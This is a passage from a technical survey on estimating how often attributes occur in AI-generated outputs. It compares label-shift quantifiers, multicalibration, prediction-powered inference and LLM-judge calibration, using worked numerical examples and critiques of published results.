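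BBSE also provides a test for whether the class shares have changed. Under label shift, the classifier's label shares can change only if the true shares do, so the evaluator can compare the classifier's outputs on the two sets. But the test depends on label shift. If smooth skin made the classifier label more generated men as women, the test would wrongly indicate a change in the share of women.

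### Expectation–maximisation

A classifier's probabilities depend on how common each class was in its training data. If women made up half of the training faces, the classifier might give an ambiguous face a 50% chance of being a woman's. That probability should be lower if women make up only a fifth of the generated faces, but the evaluator doesn't know that share.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), solve this with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps. It adjusts each item's probability to the current estimate of the class shares, then averages the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate. If g is the classifier's original probability that an image shows a woman, the adjusted probability is

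r₁ × g / [r₁ × g + r₀ × (1 − g)],

where r₁ is the current estimate of the share of women divided by their share in the training data, and r₀ is the same ratio for men.

The surgeon classifier is a simple example if it gives only two probabilities. In training data that is half women, 94.74% of the faces it flags and 9.52% of the faces it doesn't flag are women. It flags 22% of the new images.

**Iteration 1.** The estimate starts at 50%, so both ratios are 1 and the probabilities don't change. Their average is

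0.22 × 0.9474 + 0.78 × 0.0952 = 0.283.

**Iteration 2.** The ratios are now 0.283 / 0.5 = 0.565 for women and 0.717 / 0.5 = 1.435 for men. The adjusted probabilities are

flagged: 0.565 × 0.9474 / (0.565 × 0.9474 + 1.435 × 0.0526) = 0.876

unflagged: 0.565 × 0.0952 / (0.565 × 0.0952 + 1.435 × 0.9048) = 0.040

and the new estimate is 0.22 × 0.876 + 0.78 × 0.040 = 0.224.

Two more iterations give 20.7% and 20.2%, and the estimate settles at 20%. When the classifier outputs only two possible probabilities, EM converges to the Rogan–Gladen estimate whenever that estimate is between 0% and 100%. If the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be negative, EM approaches zero, so an EM estimate of zero needs the same caution as a Rogan–Gladen estimate clipped to zero. When the classifier outputs a wider range of probabilities, EM can use more information, because a score of 0.99 is stronger evidence than a score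 of 0.6.

EM assumes label shift and also needs the classifier's probabilities to be correct for the training data, but neural networks are often overconfident. If the network reported 99% for flagged images and 1% for unflagged ones, EM would treat it as having 99% sensitivity and specificity, and would estimate 21.4% for the surgeons, close to the raw 22%. The error is worse for rare attributes. For an edited model that still produces an erased concept in 1% of images, a detector with the same true error rates would flag 5.85%, and EM would reduce this only to 4.9%. Evaluators should therefore recalibrate a network's probabilities on labelled data before using EM.

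Saerens and colleagues trained networks on equal numbers of examples from two artificial classes and tested them on sets with different class shares. When one class's true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average, and a correction based on the confusion matrix estimated 18.1%. When the true share was 90%, EM estimated 85.6% and the correction estimated 80.9%. They conclude that EM is the better method.

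However, the comparison probably understated how well the confusion-matrix correction can work. The networks' reported accuracies imply raw counts of about 18% and 80%, so the correction hardly changed them. Saerens and colleagues describe measuring the error rates on the training set, where a network usually makes fewer mistakes than on new data. With error rates from separate calibration items, the correction would probably have done much better. Tasche (2017) proves that adjusted count and EM are both Fisher consistent under label shift, which means they would give the right answer if applied to the whole population instead of a sample.

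### Matching score distributions

Another family of methods compares the whole distribution of scores. The evaluator plots how the scores of each class are distributed in the calibration set, then looks for the mixture of these distributions that best matches the new outputs. In this invented example, the score is the classifier's probability that a face is a woman's:

| Score | Women in calibration set | Men in calibration set | Generated images |
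|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 5% | 85% | 69% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 15% | 10% | 11% |
| Above 0.7 | 80% | 5% | 20% |

A mixture with 10% women would put 77%, 10.5% and 12.5% of images in the three bands. With 30% women, the shares would be 61%, 11.5% and 27.5%. A mixture with 20% women matches the last column exactly, so the estimate is 20%.

A method called HDy measures the mismatch with the Hellinger distance. It multiplies the two shares in each band, takes the square root of each product, and adds up the results. The distance is the square root of one minus this sum. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Here it is 0.074 for the mixture with 10% women, 0 for 20% and 0.065 for 30%. Real samples are noisy, so even the best mixture usually has a distance above 0.

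A large remaining distance is a useful warning. Any mixture of these women and men puts between 10% and 15% of images in the middle band. If 30% of the generated images fell in that band, no mixture would fit, and the evaluator would know that the classifier scores at least one class differently in these images. A classifier that only gives flags provides much less warning, because any flagged share between its false-positive rate and its sensitivity is consistent with some true frequency.

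Kernel-density methods preserve the differences between scores that are lost within bands, and unlike HDy, they can handle more than two classes at once. They place a small, smooth bump at the score of each calibration item and add the bumps within each class to get a curve for that class. They can then find the mixture of curves that makes the new scores most probable. EM maximises a similar probability, but it infers the class distributions from the classifier's own probabilities, while the kernel method estimates them from the calibration set. The kernel method can therefore work with overconfident scores if the overconfidence is the same in the calibration set and the new data.

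Moreo and colleagues refine the kernel method. Class probabilities can't be negative and must sum to one, but the standard method's bell-shaped bumps spread beyond these limits, especially for confident classifiers, whose probabilities are mostly near 0 or 1. The refined version pulls extreme probabilities slightly towards the middle, then compares probabilities by their ratios. On 42 collections of text, tables and images, each with 2 to 100 classes, it was competitive with the best existing methods and often better than the standard kernel method.

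### The ratio estimator

*Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) generalises the correction for average scores. In place of the score, it allows any number g that a program can compute from an item, such as the width of the jaw, as long as the average of g differs between the classes. If g averages m over the new outputs, and p and n over the calibration set's positives and negatives, the estimated share of positives is (m − n) / (p − n).

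Vaz and colleagues prove that the estimator works if the distribution of g within each class stays the same, even if the images change in other ways, and they propose a statistical test of this condition. An auditor who suspects that generators change skin texture could therefore choose a g that depends on the shape of the face. The estimate would be less precise if shape separates men and women less well.

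Scores can also give more precise estimates than flags. Suppose g averages 0.85 for women and 0.10 for men, with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each class. For 1,000 surgeons, 20% of them women, and 100 calibration images of each class, Vaz and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the surgeon classifier's flags.

Vaz and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a squared error that shrinks faster than the larger of 1/n and 1/m, where n is the number of unlabelled outputs and m the number of calibration items. The ratio estimator achieves this rate once the evaluator clips impossible values to 0% or 100%. A small calibration set therefore limits every label-shift method, not only the Rogan–Gladen correction.

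These label-shift methods can fail together. In the earlier example of a generator that gives nearly everyone smooth skin, 20% of the people were women but the Rogan–Gladen estimate was 26%. BBSE, EM, HDy and the ratio estimator would all give 26% too if they used the same classifier's flags, so their agreement would not be evidence that label shift held.

### Intervals for quantifiers

Most of these methods give a single estimate, and researchers often use the bootstrap to find an interval around it. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) proposes a Bayesian alternative called Precise Quantifier. It sorts the calibration items by score, divides them into four bins of equal size, and counts the positives and negatives in each bin. It then works out which combinations of the true frequency and each class's distribution across the bins are plausible,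 given the calibration set and the new outputs. The range of plausible true frequencies gives the interval.

Tests of this method used simulated data and book, film and other reviews, with true frequencies from 0% to 100%. Its intervals were narrower than bootstrap intervals for HDy and the probabilistic adjusted count, and narrower than those from Bayesian classify and count, which uses flags instead of binned scores. They still contained the true frequency as often as they should. Bootstrapped EM was as precise or more precise in a few cases with small test sets. All the intervals were designed to contain the true frequency only 50% of the time, so the results are weaker evidence about the 95% intervals that most audits report.

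The calibration and test items in each experiment also came from the same source and differed only in class shares. An interval can be reliable under those conditions but far too narrow if the classifier behaves differently on generated outputs. Moreo and colleagues include a setting that widens the intervals from their kernel method when the model fits poorly. They choose its value on held-out calibration data, so the setting can't correct for problems that appear only in the new outputs.

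### Measuring fairness when group membership is unknown

A bank may want to know whether its software approves men and women for loans at the same rate, but not have recorded applicants' sex. Fabris and colleagues treat this as a counting problem. They train one quantifier to estimate the share of women among approved applicants and another to estimate it among rejected applicants, using a smaller calibration set of people whose sex is known.

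Suppose the bank approves 400 of 1,000 applicants, and the quantifiers estimate that women make up 30% of those approved and 50% of those rejected. That gives 120 approved and 300 rejected women, so the approval rate for women is 120/420, or 29%. The rate for men is 280/580, or 48%, so the gap is about 20 percentage points. An image auditor could use the same calculation to compare how often generated women and men smile.

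Fabris and colleagues made more than 700,000 such estimates on three sets of personal data. They used five protocols:

- change the share of each group among the people being audited
- change it in the calibration set
- reduce the size of the calibration set without changing the shares
- train the audited software on a sample in which group and outcome are artificially linked
- create a similar link by changing outcomes in its training data

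The main data set, Adult, describes 45,222 people from a 1994 US survey. The audited software predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the protected attribute is sex. The table shows the average error in the estimated gap, in percentage points:

| Method | Shares changed in audited group | Shares changed in calibration set | Calibration set varies only in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 38.2 | 23.0 | 12.0 |
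| Average probability | 29.9 | 21.3 | 1.2 |
| Adjusted classify and count | 10.3 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| Probabilistic adjusted count | 6.1 | 11.2 | 5.5 |
| EM | 5.5 | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| HDy | 11.0 | 21.9 | 4.7 |
| Reuse the calibration set's shares | 39.7 | 29.5 | 1.3 |

EM was the most accurate method when the shares changed. When they stayed the same, averaging the probabilities and assuming that the new shares equalled the old ones were both more accurate than EM. Adjusted classify and count did poorly with small calibration sets because its error rates were so uncertain. In the second protocol, some of its estimates had the largest possible error. Averaging the probabilities also did best in the fourth protocol, with an error of 0.8 points, again because the shares of men and women had not changed between the calibration set and the people being audited.

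The other data sets were harder. On credit-card records from Taiwan, EM was still the best method in the first protocol, but its average error was 19 points, which would be too large for most audits.

In the first two protocols, Fabris and colleagues changed how many men and women they sampled from each group, but not which kinds. This created label shift, which favored the methods that assume it. The results show how those methods compare when their assumption holds and how much data they need.

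A later study, *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), found that more accurate classification can come with worse estimates of group differences. The study estimates voters' race from their names and addresses. After calibration against self-reported race, adding answers from the language model Gemini raised accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4%. Yet every calibrated version, with or without a language model, gave more biased estimates of racial gaps in registration and age than the original, uncalibrated method.

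### Multicalibration and covariate shift

An ordinary calibration curve can fail under covariate shift, as in the earlier example where faces with make-up (90% women) and faces with stubble (10% women) all got the same score. A curve calibrated on equal numbers of each gives every face a 50% chance of being a woman, but the true share of women was 74% for a generator that made four faces with make-up for every one with stubble.

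Multicalibration requires the predictions to be right on average at each score level within each of many groups. An algorithm can achieve this by repeatedly finding a group and score range where the average prediction is wrong and adjusting the predictions there. In the example, it would change the predictions to 90% for faces with make-up and 10% for faces with stubble. Their average on the generator's outputs is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%, which is correct.

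Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, prove that multicalibration is sufficient for an unbiased estimate under covariate shift. The reason is easiest to see from a formula for the bias. Let w(x) be how many times more common an item x is in the new data than in the calibration population. If f(x) is the prediction and y is the true label, coded as 1 or 0, then

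bias = average over the calibration population of w(x) × [f(x) − y].

With ordinary calibration, the average of f(x) − y is −0.4 for faces with make-up and +0.4 for faces with stubble. These errors cancel in the calibration set because each group is half of it. In the new data the groups' weights are 1.6 and 0.4, so the bias is 0.5 × 1.6 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or −24 percentage points. Multicalibration makes the average error zero within each group, so changing the groups' weights adds no bias. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives a related theorem in terms of the same ratio, w(x).

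The guarantee covers many possible new populations at once, since the evaluator doesn't need to know the weights in advance. But it holds only if the groups capture how the mix of items changes. If the evaluator had grouped by age and ignored make-up and stubble, the bias could have remained. Finer groups help, but each one needs enough labels. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) points out that if every possible item were its own group, a multicalibrated predictor would have to output the exact probability for each item.

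In a simulation by Linder and colleagues, standard methods became more biased as the shift grew, while the bias of the multicalibrated estimate stayed close to zero. They then estimated employment rates in US states from census survey data, and used a language model to classify political texts from four countries. Multicalibration substantially reduced the bias in both cases. They advise evaluators to choose calibration data that cover the main features on which the new populations may differ.

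Software for multicalibration already exists. *MCGrad* (Tax, Perini and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for very large data sets. Researchers have also begun to apply the method to language models that judge other models' answers. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) reports that multicalibration reduced known biases in such judges on five benchmarks and improved their performance. These judges choose the better of two answers, so the paper does not directly test counting how often an attribute occurs.

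The advice about coverage is hard to follow when all the calibration images are photographs. Networks can separate photographs from generated images more than 98% of the time, so most generated images have few or no close matches in the calibration set. The weight w(x) would then be very large or undefined, and the theorem would not apply. The evaluator could instead define groups by features that both kinds of image share, such as hair length and expression. That would work only if, within each group and score range, photographs and generated images were equally likely to have the attribute. Adding some labelled generated images to the calibration set would be safer.

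### What unlabelled outputs cannot reveal

No quantifier can handle every kind of shift, because two generators can produce exactly the same scores but have different true frequencies. Suppose generators A and B each make 1,000 images, and a classifier scores them as follows:

| Score | Images from each generator | Women from A | Women from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 690 | 10 | 150 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 110 | 30 | 50 |
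| Above 0.7 | 200 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 400 |

Generator A matches the calibration set from the score-matching example. Generator B produces many women whom the classifier scores low, perhaps because they have short hair. The evaluator sees only the second column, which is the same for both generators. Any method that uses these scores and the same calibration set must therefore give the same estimate for A and B. The true shares are 20% and 40%, so the estimate must be off by at least 10 points for at least one of them. The label-shift methods would give 20%, which is right for A and 20 points too low for B.

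Using the pixels instead of the scores would distinguish A from B if their images differed, but it would not solve the general problem. Two labelling rules could agree on every photograph in the calibration set and disagree on a new style of generated face. The labelled photographs and unlabelled outputs would be the same whichever rule matched human judgement, so no algorithm could determine from them which rule to use. Lipton et al. and Vaz et al. both say that estimating the new class shares is impossible without some assumption.

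A weaker assumption gives a range instead of a single number. If the evaluator assumes only that sensitivity on the generated images is between 85% and 95%, and specificity between 93% and 97%, a count of 22% is compatible with true frequencies from about 17% to 23%, before allowing for sampling error. The evaluator needs evidence about how the classifier behaves on generated images to justify even these limits.

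### Tests on generated images

These methods have barely been tested on the shift from real to generated images. Teo and colleagues compared BBSE with their own correction, CLEAM, on the outputs of image generators. There appears to be no published test that calibrates EM, a score-matching method or a multicalibrated predictor on photographs and then checks its estimates against human labels of generated images.

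The existing experiments mostly use real data and change the class shares artificially. The image collections of Moreo and colleagues, for example, contain photographs of objects, clothes and house numbers, and scans of handwritten digits. Linder and colleagues' comparisons between states and countries are more realistic, because the populations differ in ways the researchers did not choose, but they use survey records and political texts. A direct test on AI-generated outputs would need human labels for outputs from several generators, to measure each method's error and check whether its interval contained the true frequency.

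## Combining human labels with classifier counts

An evaluator who labels a random sample of the outputs being counted can estimate the classifier's error rates from that sample, rather than assume that rates measured on other data still apply. The error rates in the sample differ from those in the remaining outputs only by chance.

For example, the generator that gives nearly everyone smooth skin produces 20% women, but the classifier flags 27%, and correcting that count with error rates measured on portraits lowers it only to 26%. If raters labeled a random sample of the generator's own images, they would see about 20% women, while the classifier would again flag about 27%. The evaluator would learn that the count is about seven points too high without having to find out why.

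The human-labeled sample must be random and come from the same prompts, settings and model version as the count. Skipping blurry or ambiguous images can make it non-random. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, warn that every method, including a plain average of the human labels, is biased if the chance of getting a label depends on what the label would have been.

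### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small labelled sample with a classifier's predictions on a much larger set. For a share, the estimate is

human share in the labelled sample + classifier's share in all outputs − classifier's share in the labelled sample.

Suppose the classifier flags 22% of 1,000 surgeon images as showing women, and raters label another 200 images from the same prompt. The raters see women in 44 of the 200, or 22%, while the classifier flags 47, or 23.5%. The classifier's higher rate in the labelled sample suggests that this sample happened to contain a larger share of women than the large set. The method therefore lowers the raters' figure by the difference between the two classifier rates, which gives an estimate of 22 − (23.5 − 22), or 20.5%.

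Survey statisticians call this formula the difference estimator. It works even if the classifier is no better than chance, but the classifier must not have learned from the labelled sample, because it would then make fewer mistakes there than on other outputs. Song and colleagues found that reusing training data in this way gave intervals that were too narrow.

The variance has two parts. With n unlabelled outputs and m labelled ones, it is

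q(1 − q)/n + (variance of the classifier's error)/m,

where the error is 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 for a correct decision. The surgeon classifier is right about 94% of images, so its error is usually zero and varies little. With 1,000 unlabelled and 200 labelled images, the margin is 4.2 points, compared with 5.5 for the human labels alone.

For rare attributes, prediction-powered inference can be worse than ignoring the classifier. In the earlier example of an erased concept that remains in 1% of images, direct inspection takes about 1,500 labels to estimate the frequency to within half a percentage point. Prediction-powered inference with the 90%/95% detector would need about 7,400, no matter how many images the detector processed, because the number of false alarms varies more from sample to sample than the number of images containing the concept.

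### Choosing how much weight to give the classifier

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this problem by adding a weight, λ:

human share in the labelled sample + λ × (classifier's share in all outputs − classifier's share in the labelled sample).

A weight of 0 uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. Any weight chosen in advance gives an unbiased estimate, because the two classifier shares are equal on average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that this remains true when the predictions are biased. The weight affects only the precision, and the evaluator can estimate the best one from the data. For flags, Chen and colleagues give it as

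λ = n/(n + m) × J × p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)].

For the surgeons, this weight is 0.66, so the estimate becomes 22 + 0.66 × (22 − 23.5), or 21.0%, and the margin of error falls to 3.7 points. For the erased concept, the weight is only about 0.15 even with unlimited outputs, so the detector has little effect on the estimate, and the evaluator needs about 1,320 labels instead of 1,500.

The benefit of adding the classifier depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the human and classifier labels. The best weight reduces the variance by a fraction n/(n + m) × ρ² compared with using the human labels alone. With unlimited outputs, each human label is therefore as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone. For the surgeon classifier, ρ² is 0.67, so adding the classifier is equivalent to at most tripling the number of human labels. For the erased concept, ρ² is 0.13, which is equivalent to at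 most 15% more labels.

### Comparisons with the Rogan–Gladen correction

Chen and colleagues also derive an efficient estimator, meaning one with the smallest variance possible in large samples. For flags it is simple. The evaluator finds the share of women among the flagged and unflagged images in the labelled sample, then applies these shares to all the images. If 39 of the 47 flagged images and 5 of the 153 unflagged ones show women, and the classifier flags 22.25% of all 1,200 images, the estimate is

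0.2225 × 39/47 + 0.7775 × 5/153 = 21.0%.

PPI++ gave the same figure, and the paper proves that the two methods are equivalent in large samples if the classifier gives flags. Maximum likelihood is equivalent too. Ordinary prediction-powered inference is less precise than these three, and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise. If the classifier gives scores or ratings, a flexible curve relating them to the human labels can be more precise than PPI++, which uses only a straight line.

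Rogan–Gladen loses precision because it uses the labelled sample only to measure the classifier's error rates. It does not use the number of women in the sample, which is direct evidence about the true frequency when the sample is drawn at random from the outputs being counted. When the labels come from somewhere else, that number is not evidence about those outputs. Rogan–Gladen is then still correct if the error rates are the same in both sets, while prediction-powered inference is biased if the proportion of women differs between them.

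In simulations with 2,000 items, of which 1% to 10% had human labels, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of ordinary prediction-powered inference. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

Chen and colleagues then used human votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairs of language models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. A random tenth of the votes in each data set, 41 to 49 votes, served as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and the other efficient methods, 35 to 44 for ordinary prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. By the usual formula, the labels alone would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points. With J between 0.14 and 0.46, the judges seem to have added no useful precision.

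### Bayesian classify and count

Saaro and colleagues combine the two sources differently, using a method called Bayesian classify and count. It treats the true frequency, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate as three unknowns. The human labels give a probability distribution for each, and the number of flags among the unlabelled outputs then makes some combinations more likely. A computer draws many plausible combinations, and the distribution of the true frequency among them gives the estimate and its interval. Because the true frequency can only lie between 0 and 1, the estimate is never negative. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) recommends a similar approach for small samples, where the usual error formulas can be far off, and notes that an evaluator can add expert knowledge through the prior distribution.

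The story-writing experiment by Saaro and colleagues shows how the methods differ. GPT-5 found the requested tone in 7,430 of Llama-2-7B's 10,000 stories, or 74.3%, while raters found it in 80 of the 100 they read. GPT-5 agreed on 70 of those 80 and accepted one story that the raters rejected. The published table lists only 17 stories that both rejected, so its four entries add up to 98 instead of 100. With those entries, the sensitivity is 87.5%, the false-positive rate is 1/18, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate is

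(0.743 − 0.056) / (0.875 − 0.056) = 84%.

The other estimates below assume that GPT-5 also rejected the two missing stories.

| Method | Stories with the requested tone |
|---|---|
| GPT-5's count | 74.3% |
| Human labels only | 80% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 84% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 83% |
| PPI++ | 82% |
| Bayesian classify and count (implied by the published results) | 81% to 82% |

If GPT-5 had accepted both missing stories, the Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered estimates would be one to two points lower.

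PPI++ and the Bayesian method give estimates between the human-label estimate and the Rogan–Gladen estimate because they use both kinds of evidence. Their standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for the human labels alone. All the corrected estimates are compatible with one another, and GPT-5's raw count is too low according to all of them.

### Six generators and six classifiers

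The full study covers three text generators, which wrote stories, and three image generators, which were prompted to draw a given number of animals. Each generator produced 10,000 outputs. Two researchers labelled 100 outputs per generator and settled disagreements by discussion. A small sentiment model, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-5 each classified all the stories. The object detectors YOLOv8 and DETR, as well as LLaVA, classified the pictures.

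Saaro and colleagues conclude that each generator needs its own calibration. Their image results support this. The table gives each classifier's specificity:

| Generator | Correct according to raters | YOLOv8 | DETR | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 61 of 100 | 74% | 85% | 77% |
| Stable Cascade | 5 of 100 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 65 of 100 | 91% | 94% | 89% |

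YOLOv8 accepted 10.1% of Stable Cascade's pictures. Correcting that figure with YOLOv8's error rates on Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures would give about −24%. Using its error rates on Stable Cascade's pictures gives 11%, but the sensitivity estimate comes from only five correct pictures.

The text results are weaker evidence. GPT-5's sensitivity was 86%, 88% and 88% on the three generators' stories, and differences that small could easily be chance. Its specificity is estimated from only 13 to 20 rejected stories per generator.

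The Bayesian correction improved the rankings of text generators. The sentiment model's raw counts had ranked Llama-2-7B above Llama-3.3-70B. After correction, Llama-3.3-70B's chance of being better was 74%, close to the 85% implied by the human labels alone. With GPT-5 as the classifier, that chance was 97%.

The study also expresses the classifier's contribution as an equivalent number of human labels, by comparing the precision of the combined estimate with that of the labels alone. For text, running a classifier on about 10,000 stories added the equivalent of 28 to 104 human labels, with the highest figure for GPT-5 on stories by Llama-3.3-70B. For images, the highest published value was 270, for DETR on FLUX pictures. LLaVA, which accepted none of Stable Cascade's 10,000 pictures, had a value of −33 on that generator, meaning that including it made the estimate less precise.

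The correlation formula explains why the gains are so small. For the three classifiers on Llama-3.3-70B's stories, it predicts gains of about 29, 61 and 80 extra labels, and the study reports 28, 56 and 104. A classifier multiplies the effective number of human labels, so running it on more outputs soon stops helping. In simulations of a classifier like GPT-5, raising the number of human labels from 100 to 500 increased the classifier's contribution to about 480 extra labels.

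### Image rankings that do not match the counts

Some of the published image results are inconsistent with one another. The ranking table gives Stable Diffusion 3.5 a 100% chance of being better than FLUX according to the raw counts from all three classifiers. However, DETR and LLaVA both accepted more pictures from FLUX. The table below compares the published chances with chances recalculated from the paper's counts, using PPI++ for the corrected ones:

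| Classifier | Accepted, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Accepted, FLUX | Chance from raw counts: published | Recalculated | Chance after correction: published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 6,075 | 5,878 | 100% | over 99% | 47% | 6% |
| DETR | 6,271 | 6,330 | 100% | 19% | 83% | 17% |
| LLaVA | 5,669 | 6,072 | 100% | near 0% | 62% | 27% |

Based on the human labels alone, Stable Diffusion 3.5 has a 28% chance of being better than FLUX. The recalculated figures for all three corrected classifiers also indicate that FLUX is probably better. The published figures make the correction look less successful than it was.

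The choice between PPI++ and the Bayesian method can't explain the gap, because FLUX is also ahead with every classifier in the Bayesian averages implied elsewhere in the paper. The image section of the table on extra labels is headed "Colour-Scenes", which doesn't describe pictures of animals, so some image results may come from another version of the experiment. The figure of 270 extra labels is therefore uncertain, and the correlation formula gives about 370 for the same case.

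### Constrained maximum likelihood

With few human labels, maximum likelihood can give implausible estimates of the classifier's error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict the search for each error rate to a given range.

The ranges for sensitivity and specificity come from the labelled sample, and each has a 75% chance of containing the true rate. If a sample of 200 surgeons contains 40 women and 160 men, and the classifier flags 36 of the women and 8 of the men, the range is about 82% to 94% for sensitivity and about 92% to 96% for specificity. More labels make the ranges narrower.

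The restriction reduces variance but introduces a small bias. This trade-off is clearest in their formulas in the extreme case where the evaluator fixes both rates at single values. With 200 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled surgeons, fixing the rates at their correct values would reduce the margin from 3.7 points to 2.7. But if the assumed false-positive rate were two points too low, the estimate would be about 1.5 points too high on average, and its typical error would be 2.0 points, slightly worse than the 1.9 points without any restriction. Collecting more data would reduce the variance but not this bias, so a wrong restriction does the most relative harm in large studies.

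Shen and colleagues tested the version with ranges by estimating the error rate of a toxic-comment classifier and how often the language model Alpaca-7B gives unsafe answers. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the same gain as from 10% more labels. A second version groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. It reduced the error by up to about 23% on the toxic-comment task and more than 30% on the Alpaca-7B task, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. The theory covers only fixed values, not ranges estimated from the same labels, so the evidence for the practical method is experimental.

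### Sharing one calibration set across models

Labelling a new sample for every model is expensive, so evaluators who compare many models may want to label only one model's outputs and reuse the classifier's error rates on those outputs for the other models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the effects of this reuse.

PPI++ can't avoid the problem. If the labels come from model C and the evaluator wants the frequency for model A, the estimate is

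human share for C + λ × (classifier's share for A − classifier's share for C).

The two classifier shares now differ on average, so the weight affects the bias as well as the precision. If the classifier has the same error rates on both models, a true difference of one point appears as J points, and only λ = 1/J recovers it. Fiedler proves that PPI++ with this weight is exactly the Rogan–Gladen correction, so it also needs the error rates to be equal, and a small J magnifies the error if they aren't.

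In Fiedler's main example, two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Another model, Mistral Large, read their reasoning without the final answer and judged whether it led to the correct answer. According to the answer key, the true accuracies were 76.6% for Gemma and 71.8% for Qwen.

The judge recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. It also accepted about 60% of Qwen's wrong answers. It accepted 69.9% of Gemma's answers overall, so correcting that figure with Qwen's error rates gives

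(0.699 − 0.605) / 0.383 = 25%,

about 52 points below Gemma's true accuracy. The comparison between the models went wrong too:

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw counts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

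The shared correction made a wrong result worse and still gave an interval that excluded zero. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoided this false confidence, but because the judge's J on Gemma was only 0.09, the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction and was the only method to get the direction right.

Even so, PPI++ overstated the difference by ten points. Across two judges and two label budgets, three of its four intervals for biology missed the true value. Random labelling makes the method right on average over many samples, but this result comes from a single random split of the questions. With such a weak judge, the estimate depends mostly on which questions are in the labelled third.

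Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, as it did for biology, the evaluator should not use the same error rates for both models. An interval that includes zero is not enough to justify using the same rates. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J ran from −0.25 to 0.02, and the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. Correcting both models with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0.

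A classifier can also have the same J on two models but different error rates. If sensitivity is four points higher on one model and specificity four points lower, J doesn't change, but the classifier flags more of that model's outputs however common the attribute is. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. This requires labels from every model, which removes much of the saving from sharing. Sharing makes more sense when an evaluator has already checked the classifier on a family of models and wants to repeat the measurement.

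### Weighted sampling for rare attributes

When an attribute is rare, most of the labels in a random sample go to outputs that lack it. The evaluator can instead use the classifier to choose which outputs to label, then correct for the uneven selection.

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, uses this method to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to

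views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε).

The risk score comes from an existing safety classifier. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect an item's chance of selection, and the small number ε gives even items with very low scores some chance. The estimate weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item ten times as likely to be sampled counts one tenth as much.

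The method uses the classifier's score only to choose which items to label. If the score becomes less accurate, the intervals widen, but the reweighting still prevents bias. Over a year of daily measurements in three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. Very uneven weights can reduce that benefit, because a few heavily weighted items then dominate the estimate. The team therefore also reports an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted items that would give about the same precision.

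Weighted sampling doesn't correct errors in the labels. At Pinterest, a multimodal language model supplies most of the labels, and experts check its quality on a reference set. Dobi and colleagues describe the Rogan–Gladen correction as an option but prefer to monitor the error rates and keep the main estimate simple.

The same approach could reduce the labelling needed to evaluate concept erasure. Suppose the detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 585 of an edited model's 10,000 images, and the concept actually appears in 90 of those and in 10 of the other 9,415. An evaluator could label 215 flagged and 215 unflagged images, chosen at random, and weight each group's result by the group's size. By the usual variance formula, these 430 labels would be enough to estimate the 1% frequency to within half a percentage point, while a simple random sample would need about 1,500.

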